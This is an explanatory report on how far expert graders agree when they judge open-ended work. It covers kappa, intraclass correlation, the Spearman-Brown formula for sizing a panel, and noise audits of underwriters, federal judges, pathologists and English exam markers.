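# How much expert graders agree on long, open-ended work, and how many graders each piece needs

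## How agreement between graders is measured, and what adding graders does

Long, open-ended work such as a report, an essay, a research paper or a financial model has no answer key, so someone who knows the field has to read it and judge how good it is. A second expert who reads the same piece often reaches a different judgment. Examiners, courts, insurers, hospitals and scientific journals all depend on such judgments. AI developers do too, and they pay professionals to judge the reports and spreadsheets their systems now produce. In this report, a grader is anyone who judges the quality of a piece of work (also called a marker, reader, reviewer or rater), and a deliverable is the finished piece.

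*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a common grading arrangement to test AI systems on work from 44 occupations. Three professionals from the relevant occupation each compared the AI's deliverable with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

Suppose three graders compare an AI's market analysis for a retail chain with a human's. One prefers the AI's version, another calls the two equal, and the third prefers the human's. On the benchmark's scale, these verdicts count as 1, 0.5 and 0, so they average 0.5. To use that average, you need separate statistics for how often graders like these agree, how much of their agreement would be expected by chance, and how far to trust the mean of three verdicts.

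### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two graders of the same item give the same verdict. Some studies add partial credit for near misses. Patwardhan and colleagues define the agreement between two verdicts as one minus the distance between them. In the example, the grader who called a tie has an agreement of 0.5 with both the grader who preferred the AI's version and the grader who preferred the human's. Those two have an agreement of 0 with each other, so the mean over the three pairs is one third.

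If two graders had instead preferred the AI's analysis and one the human's, the pairs would score 1, 0 and 0, which again averages one third. A panel split two to one therefore gets the same rate as a panel spread evenly over the scale. Without partial credit, the spread panel would score zero, so rates from studies with different scoring rules are hard to compare.

The agreement rate between human experts across the benchmark was 70.8%, which is less impressive than it looks because graders would often agree by chance. If graders gave scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often and ignored the work, they would match exactly in a third of cases and get half credit for scores 0.5 apart in another four ninths, for an agreement rate of about 56%.

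### Taking luck out

Chance-corrected agreement starts from that floor. The most common version for two graders is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the graders agree as often as unrelated verdicts with the same proportions would, and 1 means they always agree. With the 56% floor, an agreement rate of 70.8% becomes (0.708 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or 0.34. That figure is only an illustration, since the true floor depends on how often the graders used each verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues did not compute kappa because their verdicts are ordered (a tie lies between the two preferences). This seems a weak reason, because kappa has weighted versions for ordered verdicts, and a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, has an ordinal form.

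Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the others. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye allowed breeding. Both said yes for 52 dogs and no for one, so they agreed on 53 of 60, or 88%.

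One examiner had said yes 58 times out of 60, though, and the other 53 times. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would still say yes in about 85.4% of cases (58/60 × 53/60) and both would say no in another 0.4%, so they would agree about 85.8% of the time by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the gap between chance and 100%, which here is roughly 2.6 points out of 14.2, or 0.18.

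The researchers then moved cases from "both yes" to "both no" until the two groups were nearly equal in size, and left the seven disagreements unchanged. The agreement rate stayed at 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

| Eyes | Both yes | Split | Both no | Agreement rate | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eyes, 60 dogs | 52 | 7 | 1 | 88% | 86% | 0.18 |
| Left eyes, rebalanced | 27 | 7 | 26 | 88% | 50% | 0.77 |
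| Right eyes, 58 dogs | 51 | 1 | 6 | 98% | 80% | 0.91 |

A lopsided mix of yes and no answers does not by itself make kappa low. For the right eyes, the examiners also said yes about nine times in ten, but they said no to nearly the same few dogs, and kappa was 0.91.

The same arithmetic applies to graded work when almost every item fails. Take 100 AI deliverables and two graders who each pass four of them, with no overlap. They agree only on the 92 that both fail, so their agreement rate is 92%. Chance predicts 92.3%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario with high agreement and negative kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, this pattern affects every measure built like kappa, including those for panels of more than two graders.

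Researchers disagree about whether a low kappa means the graders are unreliable. One proposed alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is 0.77 for the left eyes. But it is twice the raw agreement rate minus one, so it ignores how often graders gave each verdict, which was the reason to doubt the raw rate. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting such indices only alongside kappa. A more useful supplement is a separate agreement rate for each verdict. The rate for "yes" is twice the number of cases both graders marked "yes", divided by that same number plus the number of disagreements, and the rate for "no" is calculated the same way. For the left eyes, agreement is 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no".

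How much agreement is enough depends on how the grades will be used. If a company only wants to know roughly what share of an AI system's deliverables fail, the two graders above are adequate, since each reports 96%, but their verdicts do not help it choose which four to send to a client. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples, and the 95% confidence interval around the left eyes' 0.18 runs from −0.02 to 0.38. Published scales that translate kappa into words do not help much. One calls 0.18 "slight" and two others call it "poor", and Kowalska and colleagues consider the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

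### How much one grader's score tells

Kappa suits verdicts that fall into a few categories. For scores on a longer scale, researchers usually measure single-grader reliability, the share of the variation in one grader's scores that reflects differences between the items. They mostly report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC).

Say that a large batch of reports differs in real merit with a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. A single grader's score misses a report's merit by an error with a variance of 150, a standard deviation of about 12 points. The scores then vary by 250 in all, of which 100 comes from the reports, so the single-grader reliability is 100/250, or 0.4. More than half of what separates two scores is the grader. (The error has three components, which noise audits in insurance, courts and medicine separate.)

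The ICC depends on how much the deliverables differ. If the same graders received reports of nearly equal merit, with a true-score variance of 25, their reliability would fall to 25/175, or 0.14, even though they graded as consistently as before. Kappa falls for much the same reason when most pieces in a batch belong to one category.

Versions of the ICC also differ in how they treat severity, a grader's steady tendency to score higher or lower than others. If one grader scores four memos 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a stricter colleague scores them 30, 40, 50 and 60, they rank the memos identically, so an ICC that ignores severity is 1. The one-way ICC, which counts every difference between the two graders' scores as error, is 0.25. An ICC that ignores severity suits a contest in which each grader scores every entry and only the order counts. The one-way ICC suits an examination with a pass mark,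 where severity affects who passes. With a pass mark of 55, three of the four memos pass with the first grader and one passes with the second. A reported ICC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

### What the average of several graders is worth

Averaging graders' scores removes part of the error, and a formula from mental testing gives the amount. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910. Brown (1910) had people cross out given letters in sets of words, and reported the reliability of one such test and of two combined. Here the formula is applied to graders instead of tests, and it can be derived using only the variance of an average.

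Call the variance of merit M and the variance of one grader's error E. Single-grader reliability is r = M / (M + E). Now let k graders score the same deliverable and take the mean. Its merit is the same for all of them, so M does not change. The sum of k independent errors has variance k × E, and dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves E/k. The reliability of the panel's average is therefore

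panel reliability = M / (M + E/k)

Multiply top and bottom by k, then divide both by M + E. Since M / (M + E) is r and E / (M + E) is 1 − r, the result is

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For the reports above, with r = 0.4, it gives these values:

| Graders | Panel reliability | Typical error of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 12.2 |
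| 2 | 0.57 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 3.3 |

The second grader adds 0.17 and the third 0.10. Going from six graders to 14 adds another 0.10 at more than twice the labour. Solving the formula for k gives the number of graders for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

With r = 0.4, a target of 0.8 requires six graders and a target of 0.9 requires 14 (13.5 rounded up). The number needed for real deliverables, which may each take a grader hours, depends on r, which has to be measured.

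Those values range widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58. The reliability of the average of all 17 professors' grades was 0.96, which matches the formula's result for 17 graders.

Reliability was much lower in *PainterBench* (2026), in which Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender had AI systems turn a starting shape into a drawing and paid non-expert crowd workers to rate each drawing's creativity from 1 to 5. They wanted a panel reliability of at least 0.75, which they calculated would take seven graders per drawing if a single grader's reliability, r, was 0.30, 12 if it was 0.20 and 27 if it was 0.10. A pilot on 30 drawings put r at 0.33, which would have meant seven graders. Because an estimate from such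 a small pilot can be inaccurate, they used the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.21, and hired 12.

In the full study, agreement between individual graders was only 0.25 (Krippendorff's ordinal alpha), and the panel of 12 reached 0.80. If we take 0.25 as the single-grader reliability, seven graders would have reached 0.70, below the target.

Panel reliability also limits how closely any other score can match the panel's. The correlation between a score and true merit is the square root of the score's reliability, so it is 0.63 for one grader with r = 0.4 and 0.89 for six such graders. An AI grader (an AI system that judges the quality of work) with no error would therefore correlate at only 0.63 with a single human grader. Comparing AI graders with single experts can easily make the experts' errors look like the AI's.

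### Majority votes

Yes-or-no verdicts have no useful average for a single deliverable, and panels usually take the majority. Suppose that each of three graders is right with probability p, independently of the others. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three can be the one who errs. Adding the two gives the chance that the majority is right:

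3p² − 2p³

If three graders are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. When each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, and 90% becomes 97%. Voting makes no difference at 50%, and below that it lowers accuracy. If each grader is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

The probability p that a grader is right can't be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from the agreement rate. This requires a large assumption, that graders make errors independently. Two such graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 71% then corresponds to p = 0.82, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time.

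But the same 71% can also arise if the graders all agree on 42% of the deliverables, which are plainly good or plainly bad, and are each equally likely to call any of the other 58% good or bad. This could happen if the work in that 58% is good by one sensible standard and bad by another. On those deliverables, a majority of three is no more right than a single grader, because it only reflects which side happened to get at least two votes.

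Three graders per deliverable are too few to distinguish these two situations, because about 56% of panels are unanimous in both. Five graders are enough, though few studies pay for that many. If every grader is right 82% of the time, about 21% of five-grader panels split three to two, compared with about 36% if 58% of the deliverables are coin tosses.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume a common standard, so that each piece has one true merit or one right verdict and graders' errors vary around it. *PainterBench* had no such standard. Its instructions told graders that there were no right or wrong answers, and each applied a personal idea of creativity. The panel average was still fairly reliable at 0.80, but it measured the average taste of that pool of crowd workers. A panel of illustrators might have a different average taste, and adding more crowd workers would not bring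 the two averages closer.

The assumption that errors are independent is the one whose failure is hardest to notice. In *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, Spearman (1910) answered critics who raised this problem about a related formula of his, which corrects correlations for measurement error. They accepted the formula for truly accidental errors, but objected that in psychology successive measurements often differ for reasons that are not accidental. A modern explainer, *Spearman-Brown formula* (2021), defines correlated errors as systematic contamination of the scores, not as unreliability.

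For the reports with r = 0.4, suppose that 30 of the error variance of 150 comes from an error every grader shares, such as a bias toward polished prose. Averaging six graders reduces the other 120 to 20 but leaves the shared 30 unchanged. Merit then accounts for 100 of the total variance of 150 in the panel's average, or 0.67, compared with 0.80 if the graders shared no error. Adding more graders can't raise that share above 0.77.

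Worse, a researcher who measures agreement will mistake the shared weakness for reliability. The graders' scores now correlate at 130/250, or 0.52, which the Spearman–Brown formula turns into 0.87 for a panel of six, so the panel looks better than before even though it is worse. Something similar may happen in law examinations, where, Nagl reports, grades rise with the length of an answer, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Length is a debatable example, since a longer answer may also cover more of the issues, but handwriting is a clear one. Graders can also share error when they see an earlier grade, because it pulls their own grades towards it.

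The formulas also treat graders as interchangeable. Spearman worked out his theory for parallel tests, defined on the Personality Project site as tests with the same true score for each person and equal error variances. Moderate differences between graders have little effect on the accuracy of the Spearman–Brown formula, provided that r is an average over the pool and the panel is drawn at random from it. When the differences are large, a panel can do worse than its best grader. If one grader is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority of the three is right 79% of the time. Usually, though, nobody knows in advance which grader is best.

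Even if all three assumptions held, graders could agree and still be wrong. Newsom compares this to darts that land close together but far from the centre of the board. Nagl notes that two sets of grades can correlate perfectly even when every grade in one set is three points too high. On the 18-point scale of German law examinations, such an error would leave the candidates' ranking unchanged but could change who passes. Agreement statistics cannot reveal the error when all the graders share it. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a known outcome or a set of items whose correct grades are already settled, and both are hard to get for most long, open-ended work.

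## Underwriters, judges and doctors given identical cases

Measuring agreement requires at least two people's verdicts on the same item, which most organisations never collect. An insurer gives each application to one underwriter (the employee who sets the price of a policy) and a court gives each defendant to one judge, so nobody learns what a colleague would have decided. Sometimes a second verdict is obtained by accident. *Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a customer who mistakenly sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The two quotes were so different that the customer took the business to a competitor.

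A noise audit makes such comparisons on purpose. The organisers write a few realistic cases, or take them from the files, and send each one to many people who do that job for a living. Those people work alone and don't know what the others answered. The organisers then measure how far the answers spread. They don't need to know the correct answer, because if two underwriters quote $9,500 and $16,700 for the same policy, at least one of them has the price wrong. Kahneman and his co-authors use the word noise for this chance variability of judgments, in a passage that the Association for Psychological Science reprinted. (Whether variation between experts is always unwanted is a harder question, though few insurers would defend it in their prices.)

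### Premiums and payouts

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company and appears in a 2021 book, also called *Noise*, by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The audit used five underwriting cases, according to Readingraphics, a publisher of book summaries, and 50 underwriters, according to *The noisy business of the law and insurance claims*, a blog post by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The relative difference between two underwriters is the gap between their quotes divided by the average of the two. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so their relative difference is 55%.

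That was also the median for the underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, so roughly half of all pairs were further apart. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%. In a survey for the book, 828 senior executives from various industries gave a median answer of 10% when asked how much variation they expected between experts. A 10% difference would separate a quote of $9,500 from one of about $10,500.

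The errors do not cancel out across customers, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on claims. Readingraphics puts the cost to the company at hundreds of millions of dollars, but this seems to be an internal estimate, and strategy+business attributes the estimate it describes to a single executive.

The insurance figures are the weakest evidence in this section. The accounts don't name the company, and it has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check how the cases were written or whether a few extreme quotes raised the numbers. The accounts also differ a little. Barnes & Thornburg gives about 50% for the underwriters, and closer to 60% at a second insurer. The second audit gives some reassurance that the first company was not unusual.

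A relative difference also cannot be turned into a reliability without knowing how much the fair premiums of the five cases differed.

### Fifty judges and the same defendants

Courts have published far more. In 1974 the federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, studied their own sentencing. All 43 active district judges and seven senior ones took part (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). Each judge received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. Probation officers prepare these reports to inform the judge about the offence and the offender.

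Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed. Chief probation officers had chosen cases that would not strike a judge as unusual. Judges returned between 39 and 49 usable sentences for each. The table gives the harshest, middle and most lenient sentence in five of the cases, leaving out fines and any probation that followed prison.

| Offence | Harshest | Middle | Most lenient |
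|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 3 years' prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison |
| Selling narcotics | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison | 1 year's prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years' prison | 3 years' prison | 4 years' probation |
| Moving stolen securities | 3 years' prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

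The disagreement extended beyond the most extreme sentences. In the extortion case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave eight years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all, and in 12 cases they still disagreed after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five most lenient sentences. Parole would have narrowed some of the gaps in prison time, but it could not have removed the difference between prison and probation.

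Experience on the bench made no visible difference to how much judges agreed. Sentences from the 32 judges appointed before 1969 varied about as much as those from the 18 newer judges. Judges in the Eastern District of New York routinely discussed sentences with two colleagues before passing them, and each had done so for at least two years. When they sentenced alone for the experiment, they still gave between five and 15 years in the extortion case.

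The judges were sentencing defendants on paper and no one went to prison, so they may have thought less carefully than they would in court. A few did return unlawful sentences. Partridge and Eldridge accepted that this could exaggerate disagreement. They expected it to matter least where judges had plenty of experience, so they looked separately at eight common types of offence and only at judges with more than five years on the bench. The spread of sentences was much the same.

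The judges also never met the defendants, but meeting them would have brought the sentences closer together only if a defendant's manner made harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. Giving every judge the same report probably hid some disagreement, because different probation officers write the reports on real defendants.

Sentencing records come from real cases, but no two cases are the same. According to *Interjudge Sentence Disparity*, the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, confined judges to a narrow range in each case. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, which draws on hundreds of thousands of federal records, still found large differences between judges afterwards. Some of those differences may come from the mix of defendants each judge saw. An audit rules out that explanation by giving every judge the same cases, but its conditions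 are artificial. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a sentence depends partly on which judge hears the case.

### Severity, pattern noise and occasion noise

Only two of the 50 judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient, so a few harsh or soft judges don't explain the spread. Partridge and Eldridge ranked all 50 from harshest to most lenient in each of 13 cases and averaged each judge's ranks. A judge exactly in the middle would average 25.5, and 29 of the 50 came within three places of that. But 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another.

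So judges differ in more than severity. A judge may be hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters, compared with colleagues, and this dependence on the particular case is called pattern noise. The same judge may also sentence the same case differently on another day, which is occasion noise. (Drift, a gradual change in severity over weeks of work, is mainly a concern in examination marking.)

An invented example shows how the three differ. Judges X and Y each sentence a fraud and a robbery, then sentence both again months later, when they have forgotten their first decisions. The sentences are in months.

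| Judge | Fraud, first time | Fraud, second time | Robbery, first time | Robbery, second time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 34 | 40 | 98 | 92 | 66 |
| Y | 46 | 40 | 62 | 68 | 54 |

The overall average is 60 months, so X is 6 months more severe than average and Y is 6 months less. Across both judges, the fraud averages 40 months and the robbery 80. If severity were the only difference, X would average 46 months for the fraud and 86 for the robbery. X actually averages 37 and 95, which is 9 months below the first figure and 9 above the second. Y deviates by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and these deviations are pattern noise. Each individual sentence is also 3 months away from that judge's own average for the case, which is occasion noise.

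The squares of these deviations add up, as variances do. Severity contributes 36, pattern noise 81 and occasion noise 9, for a total of 126. Pattern noise is almost two thirds of the disagreement, and correcting for each judge's average severity would remove less than a third. If the two judges had been compared only on the fraud case, X would have looked more lenient.

The first national survey of federal judges made a similar split with real answers. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 judges in 1979 and showed them 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case was a card with seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The time judges said the offender should actually serve averaged seven years. The book's best-known courtroom figure comes from this study. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*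 reports it as a difference of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges.

Clancy and colleagues analysed 208 judges and attributed 45% of the variance in prison time to the case and 21% to the judge's general severity. The other 34% came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to the same facts. Disagreement about how serious crimes such as fraud and bank robbery are relative to each other accounted for 11.7 of those 34 points, and differences in how judges treated the offender's record accounted for another 4.8. The 34% also includes occasion noise, which the design could not separate from pattern noise because no judge sentenced the same case twice.

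As graders, the judges have a single-grader reliability of about 0.45. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average sentence of five judges would have a reliability of 0.8. If only the ranking of offenders mattered, differences in the judges' severity would not count, and the reliability of a single judge would be 45/79, or 0.57.

The reliability of 0.45 is probably higher than it would be for a normal week's cases, which differ less than the ones on the cards. On the cards, an offender had either no arrests or twelve, and the sum involved was either under $1,000 or over $100,000. Judges agreed even less on fines and supervision after prison. The case explained 4% of the variance in fines and 1% in supervised time, while the judge's general habits explained 38% and 55%.

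Some of the pattern noise reflected judges' different aims in sentencing. For four of the cases, interviewers also asked each judge what the sentence was meant to achieve. In most cases no aim was named by a majority of judges, and judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets often gave longer terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate. But the judges named their aims after choosing the sentence, so some may have picked an aim to justify it.

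Each card gave seven facts, far fewer than a judge gets in court, and Clancy and colleagues conceded that more information might have reduced the disagreement. But they cited earlier research finding that sentencing and parole officials rely on only about five facts. They also compared their results with an analysis of actual sentences, in which record, age, role and plea had the same order of importance for bank robberies and nearly the same order for frauds. This supports using the cards to learn which facts influence judges, but it doesn't show that judges would disagree as much in court. The researchers called their figures indicators, not precise measures.

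### One slide, 115 pathologists

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested 115 pathologists from eight US states on 240 breast biopsies. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 of them, with one slide per case and no time limit. The diagnoses fell into four categories, from least to most serious: harmless tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three specialists had already read every slide independently and settled their differences by discussion, and their consensus served as the reference diagnosis.

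Of the 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the reference. The rate depended heavily on the category:

| Reference diagnosis | Matched | Too serious | Not serious enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The reference diagnoses were also judgments, made by the three specialists, who had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the slides before they met. Their separate diagnoses matched their later consensus 90.3% of the time, so inconsistency within the panel accounts for part of the gap between the pathologists and the reference.

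The main criticism is that the slides were unusually hard. PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a patient-safety site, notes that this may have inflated the error rate. Atypia made up 30% of the test, which certainly affected the overall figure. With 10% atypia, 50% harmless tissue, 15% DCIS and 25% invasive cancer, the same pathologists would have matched the reference about 85% of the time. A different mix wouldn't change the 48% match rate for atypia, however. The researchers also favoured biopsies from women with dense breast tissue, but the match rate for these was only four points lower (73% against 77%). Having a single slide per case may matter more, since pathologists in doubt couldn't get further material.

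Pathologists who are unsure of a diagnosis can also ask a colleague. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) simulated this with the same 6,900 diagnoses. Two pathologists picked at random agreed 70.4% of the time, almost the same rate as the professionals who graded work for OpenAI. But with four categories, chance would produce only about 30% agreement, so kappa was a respectable 0.58.

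In the simulation, a second pathologist read every slide, and a third read it if the first two disagreed. The final diagnosis was the one that two of them gave, or the middle one if all three differed. This reduced the share of diagnoses that differed from the reference from 24.7% to 18.1%. The majority formula for independent yes-or-no verdicts predicts about 15%. That formula fits four categories only loosely, but a smaller improvement than it predicts is what one would expect if many pathologists misread the same slides. When all three pathologists read at least ten breast cases a week, 14.3% of diagnoses differed from the reference. Under every strategy, more than a third of atypia cases were still misdiagnosed.

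Some medical studies measure occasion noise directly, which the sentencing studies did not. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course scored the same 15 tumour samples on two consecutive days. They judged whether the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1 passed a cut-off, which helps doctors choose a drug. They gave the same answer on both days 95.9% of the time with a 1% cut-off and 91.4% of the time with a 50% cut-off. They had just learned the method and may have remembered some samples, so the usual rate of agreement is probably lower.

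*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread the same breast biopsies after six months. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases, close to the 96%, 84% and 48% at which pathologists matched the panel. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but pathologists appear to agree with their own earlier atypia diagnoses about as often as with the panel's. If so, much of the disagreement about atypia is occasion noise, which debating standards would not remove.

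### Short, routine cases

None of these tasks was long. The judges in the 1979 survey sentenced 16 cases and answered several other sets of questions in an interview that lasted 90 minutes on average, so they spent an average of less than six minutes on each case. The breast pathologists reported spending an average of 16 hours on 60 slides and a teaching programme, or around a quarter of an hour per slide. Each answer was just a price, a number of months or a diagnosis. Underwriters and judges give such answers all the time, and the Second Circuit's organisers had avoided odd cases. Experts can therefore disagree widely even when the material is short, the instructions are simple and the task is familiar.

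Length can't explain the differences between categories of biopsy either. Pathologists saw one slide per case, but they agreed with the panel twice as often on invasive cancer as on atypia. Elmore and colleagues point out that breast tissue changes gradually from harmless to malignant, while the diagnostic categories have sharp boundaries. Pathologists can therefore see the same cells and disagree about which category they belong in.

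## Essays in school and university examinations

Readers may also disagree about which qualities make an essay good. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study from the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, measured how far readers differ when they are given no standard. Fifty-three readers graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability, using a nine-grade scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives.

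No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

The spread of grades is consistent with the correlation, although it sounds worse. If each reader's grades had a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of 0.31 would leave the grades for a single paper with a standard deviation of about 1.7 (2 × √0.69). The highest and lowest of 53 such grades would typically be 7 or 8 points apart, compared with just under 3 points for three grades. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel would need nine of these readers to reach a reliability of 0.8.

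More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found substantial agreement on general merit, plus five "schools of thought". They used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of readers whose grades resemble each other's more than everyone else's. One school cared most about ideas, and the other four about organisation, style and personality, mechanical correctness, and choice of words, respectively.

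These schools of thought don't seem to have matched the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a panel of only lawyers would probably not have been more consistent. But the study shows something close to a worst case, because the researchers deliberately chose a varied group to expose differences in uncontrolled grading. Examination boards select and train their markers and check them for drift during the marking season.

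### Mathematics and history in English examinations

The largest body of evidence on essay marking comes from exam boards' checks on their examiners. In England, the boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's on-screen work, typically about one answer in twenty, without telling the examiner which ones they are. The senior examiners' mark is called the definitive mark, and the grade that follows from it is the definitive grade.

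Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017 in *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for Ofqual, which regulates the exams taken at 16 (GCSEs) and 18 (A levels). Nearly all the marks came from these hidden checks. For each question, they calculated the average difference between examiners' marks and the definitive mark, and how much that difference varied. They then added the variances for all the questions in an examination. If ten questions each have an error with a standard deviation of 1 mark, the total has a standard deviation of only 3.2 marks, because some errors cancel out. From this they calculated the probability that a candidate with a given definitive total would receive the definitive grade, and averaged it over all the candidates.

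The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For most other subjects the values appear only in a chart. In the blog post *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood, a consultant who campaigns on the issue, reads the chart as showing about 0.74 for economics and 0.56 for history. Ofqual's earlier study of single papers, covered in Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*, found about 0.95 for French, 0.85 for physics and just over 0.50 for English literature.

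Marking is far more consistent in subjects with short answers and settled solutions than in those assessed by essays, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the answers' length from that of their open-endedness. Rhead and colleagues attribute the gap to mathematics questions being worth few marks and having objectively correct answers, while examiners can legitimately differ over an essay. Large errors were rare, and in every qualification the probability of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95.

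The probabilities also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are. For example, if examiners' totals differ from the definitive mark with a standard deviation of 4 and candidates are spread evenly, about 68% receive the definitive grade when each grade covers 10 marks, and 84% when each covers 20. An examination that fails to spread candidates out will therefore look badly marked. This may explain some of the gap between history and mathematics, which is a reason not to treat the figures as a ranking of examiners' skill.

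Easy hidden answers would make marking look better than it is, and awkward ones would make it look worse. An experienced examiner who commented on Sherwood's post wrote that the hidden answers often cause disagreement, partly because that is how boards detect drift. Adding the variances also assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is plausible when different people mark different questions. But a single grader who judges a long report as a whole applies the same severity and tastes throughout.

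Sherwood weighted the subjects by their numbers of candidates and concluded that about one grade in four is "wrong". Another examiner objected in the comments that two readings of an essay can differ without either being wrong. Sherwood answered that marks are inherently fuzzy, and that a certificate could report a mark such as 54 ± 4 instead of a grade. The objection is a fair criticism of the word "wrong", but a candidate can still be refused a college place because of who marked the script.

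The figure is the probability that an examiner awards the definitive grade. Two ordinary examiners award the same grade as each other less often, because both make errors. In the example with 10-mark grades, an examiner matches the definitive grade 68% of the time, but two examiners match each other only about 57% of the time. Rhead and colleagues point out, though, that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if examiners got credit for every legitimate mark.

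According to Sherwood's *Exam marking consistency Ofqual must publish data*, Ofqual has published the figures for each subject only once, in 2018. In a paper deposited in Parliament, Ofqual maintains that marking is generally good and as consistent as in other countries. A comparison by Rhead and colleagues gives this some support. On questions worth six marks, exact agreement in other published studies ranged from 46% to 75%. England's examinations fell broadly within that range, with geography near the bottom, and their rates hardly changed between 2013 and 2017.

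### A second essay or a second grader

These figures all concern the marking of existing work. A student's result also depends on the topic, since someone who writes well about a childhood memory may write badly about nuclear power. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to measure the effects of topic and grader together. It splits the variation in scores into parts due to the student, the topic, the grader and the interactions between them.

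Estimating the parts requires several essays from each student and several readings of each essay. Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman collected five of each in 1966. The analysis then asks how much scores change when only the topic changes, when only the grader changes, and so on. An invented example with a total variance of 100 shows what can be done with the results:

| Source of variation | Variance |
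|---|---|
| Student's general writing ability | 40 |
| Student and topic (some topics suit some students) | 25 |
| Student and grader (some graders like some students' writing) | 5 |
| Everything else, including occasion noise | 30 |

The table leaves out graders' severity and the difficulty of topics, which matter for a pass mark but not for ranking students who all write on the same topics and have the same graders.

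If each student writes t essays and the same g graders read all of them, then

reliability = 40 / (40 + 25/t + 5/g + 30/(t × g))

More essays shrink the topic term and more graders shrink the grader term. If a different grader reads each essay, every kind of error is simply divided by the number of essays. The choices compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Readings per student | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
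| One essay, one grader | 1 | 0.40 |
| One essay, two graders | 2 | 0.48 |
| Two essays, one grader reads both | 2 | 0.55 |
| Two essays, a different grader for each | 2 | 0.57 |
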